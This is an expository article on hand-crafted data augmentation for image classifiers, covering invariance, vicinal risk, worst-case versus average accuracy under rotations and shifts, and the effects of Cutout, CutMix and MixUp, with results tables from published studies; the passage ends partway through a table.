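# Hand-Crafted Data Augmentation and Robustness: What MixUp, Cutout and Rotations Teach a Model

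## Robustness, invariance and what augmentation asks of a model

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its data. In the hand-crafted kind, a person chooses the alterations, such as rotating each picture by a random angle, covering part of it with a grey square, or blending it with another picture. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) traces related ideas to 1992, when Baird built a generator of artificially degraded images. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the current era of image recognition in 2012, was already trained with data augmentation.

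Engineers use augmentation to make models more accurate on ordinary images and more robust, meaning that the models still answer correctly when something disturbs their input. The usual explanation for the gain in robustness is that the models learn invariance. For example, a model trained on rotated images of cats learns to ignore rotation. Checking that explanation requires more exact terms than "ignore" and "robust".

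### Classifiers, losses and two datasets

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$, a grid of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters, often many millions of numbers, to lower the average of a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ over a set of labelled images. The loss measures how far the output is from the correct answer $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, though squared error makes the algebra easier. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered test images that were not used in training.

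Research in this field often uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, and is small enough for an experimenter to train dozens of networks on it. ImageNet, in its standard form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network (one that slides the same filters across the whole image). It reached 63.5% accuracy without augmentation and 70.1% with random resized crops, which cut out a patch covering 8% to 100% of the picture and rescale it to a standard size. This gain in clean accuracy is not by itself evidence about robustness.

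### Invariance and equivariance

Write $g$ for a transformation, such as a rotation by 20 degrees, and $gx$ for the transformed image. In the definition that Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, use, a function is invariant under a set $G$ of transformations if

$$f(gx) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in } G \text{ and every } x.$$

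Exact invariance is demanding because it must hold for every $x$, including images that nobody has ever collected. Much of the literature uses weaker properties, under names such as "insensitivity" or "local invariance". A function is approximately invariant if its output changes by no more than some tolerance, $\lVert f(gx) - f(x)\rVert \le \varepsilon$, on the images and transformations being considered. It is locally invariant if its output stays the same only for small transformations, such as rotations under five degrees.

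Equivariance is the more general property. The output may change, but it has to change in a corresponding way:

$$f(gx) = g' f(x),$$

where $g'$ is a transformation of the output that matches $g$. If a program draws boxes around faces and the photograph shifts ten pixels to the right, the boxes should shift ten pixels too. Invariance is the special case in which $g'$ does nothing.

It helps to distinguish an augmentation's nominal invariance, which people say it imposes, from the learned invariance measured in the trained model. Invariance also doesn't make a model accurate. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" is exactly invariant under any transformation, but its accuracy is 10%.

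### Four kinds of robustness

A tester can choose a set of transformations, for example thirty rotation angles, and score the classifier on them in two ways. Average-case accuracy is the accuracy under a transformation drawn at random from the set. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every transformation in the set. The two scores can differ greatly. A classifier that errs on each image at exactly one of the thirty angles has an average-case accuracy of about 97% and a worst-case accuracy of zero.

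Corruption robustness concerns images degraded by noise, blur, weather or compression of kinds that training did not include. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, take over the standard definition,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

which is the accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over a collection $C$ of corruptions. The corruption arrives by chance, so the score is again an average.

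Under a natural shift, the test images differ from the training images because people collected them with different cameras, or in different places or years. This difference can't be written as a function $c$, and the score is plain accuracy on the new images.

Adversarial robustness is measured against an attacker who may add any pattern $\delta$ to the image as long as its size stays within a small limit, $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$. The classifier is counted as correct on an image only if $f(x+\delta)$ gives the right class for every such pattern. This is a worst-case score like the one for rotations, but over a vastly larger set, because the attacker can change each pixel separately. A gain on one of these four scores need not carry over to the others, so the claim that augmentation improves robustness is incomplete unless it specifies the disturbance.

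### The families of augmentation

Siedel and colleagues separate rule-based augmentation from model-guided methods, in which a second neural network generates or restyles the training images. The rule-based methods, which are the hand-crafted ones, fall into a few families:

- Geometric changes move the picture's content about: flips, crops, shifts, rotations, shears, changes of scale.
- Colour changes leave everything in place and alter brightness, contrast, saturation or hue; adding random pixel noise is a near relative.
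- Erasing hides part of the image, as when Cutout paints a grey square at a random position or Random Erasing fills a rectangle.
- Mixing combines two training images and their labels: MixUp blends them pixel by pixel, CutMix pastes a rectangle of one into the other, and FMix does the same with irregular shapes.
- Random compositions draw operations and strengths from a list of geometric and colour changes, with odds that a search procedure has tuned (AutoAugment) or by simple random choice (TrivialAugment); AugMix also blends the results.

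Practitioners freely combine these methods. Siedel and colleagues note that the best pretrained image classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used software library, were trained with TrivialAugment, CutMix, MixUp and Random Erasing together.

The augmentation families differ in how they relate to invariance. For mirroring, the nominal invariance is obvious, since a mirrored cat is still a cat and mirrored cats occur in the world about as often as unmirrored ones. Chen and colleagues build their theory on symmetries of this sort and set noise, masking and blending apart as "fundamentally different", because adding noise always changes the distribution of images. Mixing is even further from invariance, because its target is a soft label that divides the probability among classes, such as 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, and changes with the proportions of the blend. The property that mixing nominally imposes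 is therefore closer to equivariance.

### Training on a neighbourhood

One account does cover all the families. What an engineer would like to make small is the expected risk, the average loss over everything the classifier might meet:

$$R(f) = \int \ell(f(x), y)\, dP(x,y).$$

Nobody knows the distribution $P$, so ordinary training minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples instead, the empirical risk. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), a paper on MixUp-based training, describes the drawback: all the probability now sits on isolated points, and the loss constrains the function only there. In 2001 Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, worked out a remedy. They replaced each training point $x_i$ with a small cloud of probability $P_{x_i}$ around it, its vicinity, and minimised the average loss over the clouds:

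$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ell(f(x), y_i)\, dP_{x_i}(x).$$

A round Gaussian cloud amounts to adding random noise to the inputs, but the cloud can also have other shapes. In Chapelle and colleagues' example from character recognition, shifted and rotated copies of every character are added to the training set. In the limit, each example becomes a distribution that stretches along the directions of shift and rotation. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, describe this as injecting prior knowledge about the neighbourhood of each sample, which is fair, since whoever designs the cloud decides which images should count as neighbours. MixUp fits as well. *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* (2020) presents MixUp's cloud alongside the Gaussian one, with an image's neighbours defined as its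 blends with the other training images. The label has to change with the blend. The formula above doesn't provide for this because it keeps $y_i$ fixed, but Chapelle and colleagues explicitly allow other estimates of the joint distribution of images and labels.

How well this works depends on the clouds. If together they come close to the true $P$, even a model flexible enough to fit anything can do well. If they are poor, the model has to be restrained in some other way. The 2001 experiments used round clouds and small training sets. When trained to tell handwritten ones from other digits, with 250 examples of each, a support vector machine, a standard method of the time, had an error of 3.34%, compared with 2.79% for the vicinal method. Chapelle and colleagues admitted that they lacked a full theory of why. Theory has advanced since then, but Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The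 geometry of invariant learning*, still call the theoretical role of augmentation "only partially understood".

### What the augmented loss penalises

When the cloud around an image consists of randomly transformed copies with the label kept, the vicinal risk becomes the augmented loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\ell(f(g x_i), y_i)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_g$ stands for the average over random draws of $g$. Training estimates this average by sampling instead of computing it in full. Each training step takes a small batch of images, applies one random transformation to each, and updates the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on those copies. Chen and colleagues show that each update is an unbiased estimate of the corresponding step on the full augmented loss, so the averaging happens over the course of training.

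With squared error one can see exactly what this loss contains. Take a single image, let $f(gx)$ be the probability that the model gives to the right class after transformation $g$, and let $y = 1$ be the target. Call the mean prediction $m = \mathbb{E}_g[f(gx)]$. Then split the error into two pieces,

$$f(gx) - y = \big(f(gx) - m\big) + \big(m - y\big),$$

square both sides and average over $g$. The cross term is $2(m-y)\,\mathbb{E}_g[f(gx) - m]$, which is zero because $m$ is the mean. What remains is

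$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[(f(gx) - y)^2\big] = (m-y)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_g\big[f(gx)\big].$$

The augmented loss equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions. Suppose the model outputs 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three rotations of a cat, and the target is 1. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49, and their average is 0.17. The mean prediction is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. The predictions deviate from that mean by 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4, which gives a variance of 0.08 and brings the sum to 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17.

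The variance pushes the model towards invariance. If the training program instead averages the three predictions first and computes one loss from the result, the variance drops out, and the loss for the cat above is 0.09 however widely the predictions scatter around 0.7. Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, compared averaging losses with averaging predictions on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class sibling of CIFAR-10, using sixteen copies of each image. Averaging the losses gave 75.0% accuracy, averaging the predicted probabilities 72.5%, and averaging the raw scores behind the probabilities 64.3%. Averaging the losses also produced the most similar predictions across copies. The result may depend on the architecture, since Botev and colleagues also reproduced an earlier, contrary finding on a network with batch normalisation,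 a common rescaling step that their own networks lacked.

For other losses the split is approximate. Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, derive it for kernel classifiers, which are linear models on top of fixed features. The two parts are the loss at the averaged features and a variance term weighted by the curvature of the loss. With squared error the curvature is constant and the split is exact. With two-class cross-entropy the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so the loss penalizes a confident model very little when its scores vary from one rotation to the next.

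Even with squared error, the pressure towards invariance is weaker than it looks. The loss is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance, so a model can lower it by accepting some variance in exchange for a more accurate mean. With a target of 1, predictions of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5 on the three rotations give a loss of 0.083, while a perfectly invariant 0.7 on all three gives 0.09. The loss is also an average over transformations. A model that outputs 1 on ninety-nine rotations and 0 on the hundredth has a loss of 0.01, the same as a model that outputs 0.9 on all hundred, but an attacker who can choose the angle will always defeat the first model and never the second. The outer sum covers only training images, so variance on any other image does not affect the loss.

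Lyle and colleagues conclude that augmentation minimises an averaged risk but does not generally yield an invariant function. They prove an exception for linear models with a strictly convex loss, under transformations that act linearly and form a group (a set in which one can combine and undo transformations). In that case the best solution has the symmetry in its weights, so it is invariant on every image, seen or unseen. No such guarantee covers deep networks, which are not linear. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) attributes the weakness to the fact that augmentation changes the distribution of the data and not the model itself, so it encourages symmetry only indirectly.

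### Four premises

Papers usually take a sentence or so to argue that augmentation leads to robustness, saying roughly that training on label-preserving transformations makes the classifier invariant to them. This section reconstructs the steps this argument needs.

1. The alteration keeps the right answer. This fails if the transformation can turn a member of one class into a member of another, as half a turn makes a 9 out of a 6.
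2. A low augmented loss gives constant answers on altered training images. This fails if the loss is low on average while a few transformations still produce errors.
3. This constancy carries over to new images. This fails if the network has fitted the altered training images without acquiring a general indifference to the alteration.
4. The disturbances that the model meets in use resemble those in its training. This fails if the engineer trained for rotation and the camera delivers fog.

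Each premise can fail while the others hold, so a measurement that supports one does not confirm the rest. The conclusion can also be true even if the argument for it is bad. Lyle and colleagues mention that augmentation sometimes helps on test sets that do not contain the transformation, which suggests that it does not work only through invariance. A gain in robustness therefore does not show that the model became invariant.

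Whether an altered image keeps its correct label depends partly on how strong the alteration is. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) points out that when an alteration can turn one image into another, exact invariance forces the model to give both the same output. Alterations that don't do this can still introduce bias. Chen and colleagues show that if the transformed images are distributed only roughly like the originals, averaging over them reduces the variance of what the model learns but biases it. Bouyahia and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in terms of the largest displacement that a set of transformations can cause. Small displacements stay faithful to the data but regularise little, while large ones make learning more stable but add more bias.

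Two small experiments disagree on whether invariance learned from augmentation carries over to images unlike the training data. Lyle and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, and then measured how much the predictions varied when they rotated test images. The variation was low on new digits and fell during training. On FashionMNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the same format, it was higher and rose during training. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) reports that, for two-layer networks trained with augmentation on MNIST, the departure from invariance did not grow significantly on a completely different dataset and shrank with more training data. Both experiments used tiny networks on tiny grey images, so neither settles much about large classifiers of photographs.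 The networks in both stayed close to invariant on images like those they had trained on, which matters for the premise. But natural shifts involve images further from the training data, where the two results disagree.

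## Rotations and shifts: average and worst-case accuracy

Premise 2 is that a model with a low augmented loss gives constant answers on altered images. This is easiest to check with rotations and shifts, because three numbers describe them fully (an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift) and a tester can try nearly the whole range. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) did so in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, using image classifiers close to the best of their time. They scored the networks on test images, so the results also bear on premise 3, though the average-case scores help to tell the two premises apart.

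### How a program rotates a picture

With the centre of the image as the point (0, 0), a rotation by an angle $\theta$ followed by a shift of $(\delta u, \delta v)$ pixels moves the pixel at $(u, v)$ to

$$(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u,\;\; u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v).$$

Under a rotation by 30 degrees, a pixel ten places to the right of the centre lands at (8.66, 5). There is no pixel at 8.66. Programs usually get around this by running the map backwards. For every pixel of the new picture they compute the position in the old one that it comes from, and they estimate the colour there from the four surrounding pixels. In bilinear interpolation, which Engstrom and colleagues use, a position that lies a fraction $a$ of the way across and $b$ of the way down between four pixels gets the value

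$$(1-a)(1-b)\,I_{00} + a(1-b)\,I_{10} + (1-a)b\,I_{01} + ab\,I_{11}.$$

At a point midway between four neighbouring pixels, the interpolated value is their average, so a fine checkerboard of black and white comes out grey. A computed rotation therefore blurs the image slightly.

Rotating a square picture by 30 degrees also pushes about 15% of it out of the frame and leaves an equal area empty in the corners, which is usually filled with black. Because the lost parts can't be recovered, turning a picture by 20 degrees and then back does not restore the original. And if rotations are limited to 30 degrees, two permitted turns of 20 degrees add up to more than the limit. These rotations therefore don't form a group, so the guarantee that Lyle and colleagues proved for linear models does not cover them.

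### Searching for a setting that fails

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. They looked for misclassifications within this range in four ways:

- A single random draw, which gives the average-case accuracy.
- Worst-of-10, which draws ten random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
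- A gradient attack, which starts from a random setting and takes 200 small steps in whatever direction raises the loss.
- Grid search, which tries five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination. That makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings, and an image counts as correct only if all 775 answers are.

Even the grid leaves out some rotations and shifts, since neighbouring angles are two degrees apart and neighbouring shifts on ImageNet are 12 pixels apart. The true worst-case accuracy may therefore be lower than the grid accuracy, but not higher.

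The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Augmented" networks were trained on random rotations and shifts from the same range that the attacks use. "No crops" means the standard recipe without its random crops.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Random draw | Grid | Grid, shifts only | Grid, rotations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 2.80 | 66.17 | 24.71 |
| | No crops | 90.34 | 54.64 | 1.86 | 46.07 | 18.34 |
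| | Augmented | 90.02 | 90.92 | 58.90 | 79.01 | 76.33 |
| | Worst of 10 | 91.34 | 92.35 | 69.17 | 83.01 | 81.82 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 31.42 | 60.42 | 44.98 |
| | No crops | 70.81 | 59.09 | 16.52 | 45.17 | 34.17 |
| | Augmented | 65.96 | 68.60 | 32.90 | 45.72 | 47.25 |
| | Worst of 10 | 76.14 | 73.19 | 52.76 | 61.18 | 61.06 |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation raises grid accuracy from 2.80% to 58.90% and lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points. Average-case accuracy reaches 90.92%, slightly above clean accuracy, so on average the training carried over to new images. A gap remains between the average and the worst case. The grid includes the unaltered image, so for about 31% of the test images the network is right on the original but wrong at some other setting. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the gap nearly closes, as augmentation raises grid accuracy from 26.02% to 95.79%.

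The results look much worse on ImageNet. Grid accuracy rises only from 31.42% to 32.90%, while clean accuracy falls by ten points and accuracy under the shifts-only grid falls from 60.42% to 45.72%. This may be partly because the standard network was already trained with a similar augmentation, the random crops in the usual ImageNet recipe, which shift the image content. Without crops, grid accuracy is 16.52%. The augmented network's accuracy under shifts is also very close to that of the network without crops, as would be expected if rotations and shifts had replaced the crops in its training.

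The augmented ImageNet network classifies fewer unaltered images correctly than the standard network, but its correct answers are somewhat more stable. Of the images it gets right unaltered, 50% stay right across the whole grid of rotations and shifts, compared with 41% for the standard network.

### Why average and worst case part

Suppose that a network misclassifies an image at 5 of the 775 settings. Its average-case accuracy on that image is 770/775, or 99.4%, and the image still counts as a worst-case failure. More generally, let $e(x,g)$ be 1 if the network is wrong on image $x$ at setting $g$ and 0 if it is right. For every image,

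$$\frac{1}{775}\sum_{g} e(x,g) \;\le\; \max_{g} e(x,g) \;\le\; \sum_{g} e(x,g).$$

Averaged over the test images, the worst-case error rate lies between the average-case error rate and 775 times that rate. A network reaches the upper limit only if it never misclassifies the same image at more than one setting. Real networks stay well below this limit because their errors cluster on the same images. If the augmented CIFAR-10 network's 9% of errors fell independently across images and settings, almost no image would be classified correctly at all 775 settings, but 58.90% are.

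The five bad settings barely raise the augmented loss because it is an average. Training also rarely samples them. It draws one setting each time it processes the image, so if it drew from the grid, there would be a roughly even chance that a hundred passes through the data would include none of the five.

### Scattered angles and failed gradient attacks

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles at which networks failed on individual images and found that these angles do not form a single interval. A network can be right at 10 degrees, wrong at 14 and right again at 18. For most images, networks failed at only a small number of settings, but for a significant fraction of images they failed at a fifth or more of the settings in the grid.

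This irregularity makes gradient attacks ineffective. A gradient gives only the slope of the loss at the current setting, and following it uphill leads to the nearest peak. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss, plotted against angle and shift, has many low peaks where the model's answer is still correct. On MNIST it also has large flat regions where the slope gives no direction. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the gradient attack left an accuracy of 62.69%, compared with 20.13% for worst-of-10 and 2.80% for the grid. A single random draw left 60.93%, so 200 gradient steps were no more effective than one random draw. The results on ImageNet were similar, with 63.12% accuracy after the gradient attack and 63.39% after a random draw.

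For pixel attacks, by contrast, gradient methods consistently find high losses. An engineer who tests rotations with gradients too will therefore greatly overestimate the network's robustness. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed on a grid of the same size that exhaustive search finds the most errors, though the paper is mainly about penalising a network whose outputs differ between an image and its altered copy. Robustness to pixel attacks doesn't transfer to rotations. Networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained against pixel attacks had a grid accuracy of 6.02% on CIFAR-10 and 1.20% on MNIST, the latter far below the standard network's.

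### Training on the worst of ten draws, and voting

If the problem is that random draws seldom hit a bad setting, one remedy is to search for bad settings during training. Worst-of-10 training draws ten settings for each image, computes the loss at each, and updates the parameters using only the copy with the highest loss. For the image with five bad settings out of 775, this raises the chance that a training step includes one of them from 0.6% to 6.3%, and when it does, the update uses only that copy. The ten settings require ten evaluations of the network but only one parameter update, so training takes roughly six times as long.

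On ImageNet the method raises grid accuracy to 52.76%, with a clean accuracy of 76.14%, as good as the standard network's. A ResNet-50 can evidently learn from rotated ImageNet images without losing accuracy on upright ones, which makes it more likely that something other than the rotations caused the ten-point loss under plain augmentation. On CIFAR-10 grid accuracy rises to 69.17%. Both figures are still more than twenty points below clean accuracy, and ten draws cover little of the range. Engstrom and colleagues expected better searches to help further, but more draws soon require too much computation.

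Majority voting works at test time and doesn't require any change to training. The program makes several copies of the incoming image with random rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5%, classifies each, and outputs the most common answer. When the rotations and shifts that cause errors are few and scattered, most copies avoid them. Voting raised the augmented CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under grid attack from 58.90% to 69.65%. It raised the accuracy of a worst-of-10 network trained on a wider range, up to 40 degrees and 4 pixels, from 71.15% to 81.52%. The wider range probably helps because voting can rotate an image by another 15 degrees after the attacker has rotated it by 30. On ImageNet, the best combination of worst-of-10 training and voting reached 56.45%.

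Voting depends on the network having already learned to handle rotated copies. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, voting cut clean accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37%, and on the standard MNIST network it lowered grid accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%.

### What the black corners reveal

A rotation pushes part of the picture out of the frame, but this missing content can't be the main cause of the networks' failures. Engstrom and colleagues placed every image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained networks on the padded images. The standard ImageNet network then had a grid accuracy of 15.38%, about half of what it had without the canvas.

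Augmentation also helps more with the canvas, raising ImageNet grid accuracy from 15.38% to 28.51%. Accuracy under shifts alone rises from 28.03% to 45.33%, whereas it fell in the main experiment. Clean accuracy still drops by nine points. The finding that augmentation gains almost nothing on ImageNet therefore depends partly on the experimental setup.

A further test on CIFAR-10 says more about what the networks learned. Instead of filling the empty corners with black, the program can fill them with a mirror image of the adjacent part of the picture. Grid accuracy, in per cent, then depends heavily on whether the filling in the test matches the filling in training:

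| Filling in training | Tested with black | Tested with mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.87 | 40.55 |
| Mirrored | 41.46 | 53.95 |
| Alternating at random | 56.95 | 52.60 |

Both columns use the same angles, shifts and objects, so a network that had simply learned to ignore rotation should not lose 19 points because the corners look different. It more likely learned to give consistent answers on rotated images with black wedges in the corners, which is invariance to rotation only as a certain program performs it. The wedges may even help the network, since their shape reveals the angle, although this experiment can't show whether it uses them. It is also possible that mirrored corners lower accuracy simply because they are unfamiliar, whatever the angle. Average-case accuracy changes much less, falling from 91.09% to 87.67% for the network trained with black corners.

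### Vision transformers and vision-language models

All of these networks were convolutional. Many recent vision models are transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process them as a sequence. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports a larger grid attack on transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The grid combines nine horizontal shifts, nine vertical shifts and 31 angles, for a total of 2,511 settings. Transformers with 16-by-16-pixel patches did about as well as convolutional networks of comparable size, so both were vulnerable. Transformers with 32-by-32-pixel patches did clearly worse.

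Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that rotation still lowers accuracy, though they mostly report average-case scores. None of the studies below repeats the exhaustive search on a recent network trained with rotations, so the current size of the worst-case gap is uncertain. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, rotated ImageNet pictures by random multiples of 45 degrees. The accuracy of a vision transformer without special rotation training fell from 79.4% to 58.8%. CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images on the web, fell from 77.1% to 67.0%. As a control, they turned the rotated pictures back upright before classifying them, and the transformer scored 77.4%, so blurring and lost corners explain 2 of the 20.6 points it lost. For networks trained with rotation augmentation, they cite average-case losses of 2.6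 to 6.1 points on CIFAR-10 and two similar small datasets.

Quarter turns of a square picture need no interpolation and leave no empty corners, so they test rotation by itself. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) runs this test on VMamba, a recent alternative to the transformer, trained on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet with random rotations through the full circle. Accuracy still varied between 85.00% and 86.50% over the four quarter turns, and accuracy on upright images fell from 87.96% to 86.50%. The paper's own network, which has rotation built into the architecture, stayed between 88.44% and 88.58%. VMamba's spread of 1.5 points compares averages, so far more than 1.5% of the images may change their predicted label from one turn to the next.

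For vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, the evidence is less direct. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, altered the pictures in a general question-answering test and averaged the results over nine openly available models. Flipping the picture upside down lowered the average score by 10.3 points, and mirroring it lowered the score by 6.9. Some of these losses may not reflect model errors, since mirroring changes the correct answer to a question about what stands on the left. Rotation alone was not among the most harmful alterations. The largest losses, of 26 to 34 points, came from an upsampling operation, and Saxena and colleagues suspect that interpolation disturbs the fine statistics of the image patches. They recommend more geometric augmentation during training. Because they fixed one random draw per image, their scores are closer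 to average-case than worst-case accuracy.

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, asked models whether rotating one picture could produce another. With photographs, which they rotated only by quarter turns to avoid blank corners, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the rotated copies and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. With handwritten characters from fifty scripts, they recognised 70% and 55%. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, recognised 19% of the photographs and almost always answered no. A model can fail this matching task while correctly naming the object in both pictures. Qiu and colleagues also tested invariance more directly by comparing the internal features that several image encoders compute for a character and for its rotated copy. The features became less similar as the angle grew.

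The closest measurement to a worst case in a recent model varies the viewpoint, moving the camera around the object instead of tilting the camera. Singhal and colleagues rendered three-dimensional objects from many directions and ranked each object's views from easiest to hardest. A fine-tuned CLIP classified 12.0% of the hardest views correctly. Some views hide too much for any classifier, and *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) gives the example of a painting whose structure the viewpoint hides. But much of the loss was avoidable. Singhal and colleagues used a generative model to produce other views of the object from the hard one, then classified the most typical-looking view, which raised accuracy to 62.0%. Averaging the outputs over ten randomly chosen generated views, a method related to majority voting, did about as well, at 63.7%.

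## Cutout and CutMix: hiding or replacing part of an image

Cutout covers part of a training image with a box, and CutMix replaces part of it with a piece of another image, whereas rotation keeps almost everything in view. Training on Cutout or CutMix images might teach a network to recognise partly hidden objects, such as a car behind a tree. But these images also contain things that ordinary photographs rarely do, such as a perfectly flat grey square, so it is hard to tell what a network has learned from them.

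### Cutout

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, describe a procedure that takes a few lines of code:

1. Rescale the pixel values so that they average zero over the dataset.
2. Pick a random pixel of the training image as the centre of a square of fixed size.
3. Set every pixel inside the square to zero, which is now the average colour, and ignore any part of the square that falls outside the image.
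4. Train on the result with the original label, and pick a new centre the next time the image comes up.

Letting the square extend past the border in step 3 turned out to be critical for accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the square measures 16 by 16 pixels and would cover a quarter of the image if it fit entirely inside. With a random centre, about 72% of squares cross the border, so the average square hides only 19% of the image, and one centred on a corner pixel hides about 6%. DeVries and Taylor think the network needs some examples in which most of the image is visible. Keeping the whole square inside the image but applying it to only half of the images worked about as well.

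Random Erasing, a close relative, varies the size and proportions of the rectangle and fills it with random pixel values.

Cutout grew out of dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training. Dropout does little in convolutional layers, partly because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so the remaining ones make up for those that are missing. Cutout removes a solid square of the image, which takes out most of the neighbours that could fill in for a missing pixel.

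Cutout improved accuracy enough to set records in 2017. Used with the usual flips and crops, it lowered the CIFAR-10 test error of a ResNet-18 from 4.72% to 3.99%, and a larger network's from 3.87% to 3.08%. Added to the best model of the time, it lowered the error from 2.86% to 2.56%. The ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-100 fell less, from 22.46% to 21.96%.

Larger squares improved accuracy up to a point, after which it fell, eventually below that of a network trained without Cutout. The best square for CIFAR-100 was only 8 by 8 pixels, a quarter of the area that worked best on CIFAR-10. DeVries and Taylor suggest that fine distinctions depend on small details, which the surrounding context can't easily replace. CIFAR-100 has five classes of tree, for example, and a square that leaves a tree recognisable as a tree may still hide the details that identify it as a maple. Whether Premise 1 (that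 the alteration keeps the right answer) holds therefore depends on the classes as well as the size of the square.

### CutMix and FMix

The grey square wastes training pixels. CutMix, which Yun and colleagues introduced in 2019, fills the hole with the corresponding part of another training image. The program draws a mixing proportion $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and places a rectangle with sides $w\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and $h\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ at random in an image of width $w$ and height $h$. The rectangle's area is then a share $1-\lambda$ of the image. With a mask $m$ that is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, the new image and its soft label are

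$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x_1 + (1-m) \odot x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda) y_2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For $\lambda = 0.7$ and a CIFAR-10 picture of a cat, the program pastes in a square of about 17.5 pixels a side from, say, a picture of a dog, and the label becomes 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The label depends only on area. If the pasted square contains nothing but lawn, the target is still 0.3 dog.

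Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020), in *FMix*, objected to rectangular masks because they limit the number of possible masks and put straight edges into the training images. FMix generates a smooth random greyscale image from low spatial frequencies and sets a brightness threshold so that a share $\lambda$ of the pixels lies above it. The pixels above the threshold come from the first training image and the rest from the second, so the mixed regions have irregular shapes. As in CutMix, each image's label is weighted by its share of the area. Harris and colleagues reported a new record on CIFAR-10 for a single model trained without outside data.

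They also argue that pasting distorts the data less than blending, because a convolutional filter covers a small area that will usually contain only one of the two pictures. To test this, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, and estimated how much information the compressed form kept about unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The estimate was 78.1 after ordinary training, 83.2 after CutMix and 70.4 after MixUp. They did not expect these representations to match those of a classifier, so the result supports the argument only indirectly.

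In *MergeMix*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, which reached 65.8% accuracy without mixing, 70.4% with FMix and 74.2% with CutMix. When they fine-tuned a pretrained transformer of the same size on narrower subjects, CutMix raised accuracy in identifying car models from 86.8% to 88.4%, but lowered it for aircraft models from 77.6% to 75.7% and for bird species from 82.1% to 81.7%. The two drops in accuracy are consistent with DeVries and Taylor's remark about small details.

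### Accuracy with part of the image covered

All of these gains are in clean accuracy, but the main motivation for Cutout was occlusion, where something in front of an object hides part of it. Cutout nominally teaches invariance to occlusion, meaning that the model's output stays the same when a box covers part of the image.

The obvious test is to cover part of each test image and count correct answers. Jin and colleagues did this for small vision transformers on ImageNet, with these accuracies in per cent:

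| Training | Nothing covered | 50% covered | 80% covered | 90% covered | Loss from 0% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mixing | 75.46 | 67.94 | 51.65 | 34.08 | 7.52 |
| MixUp | 78.74 | 71.85 | 51.45 | 33.08 | 6.89 |
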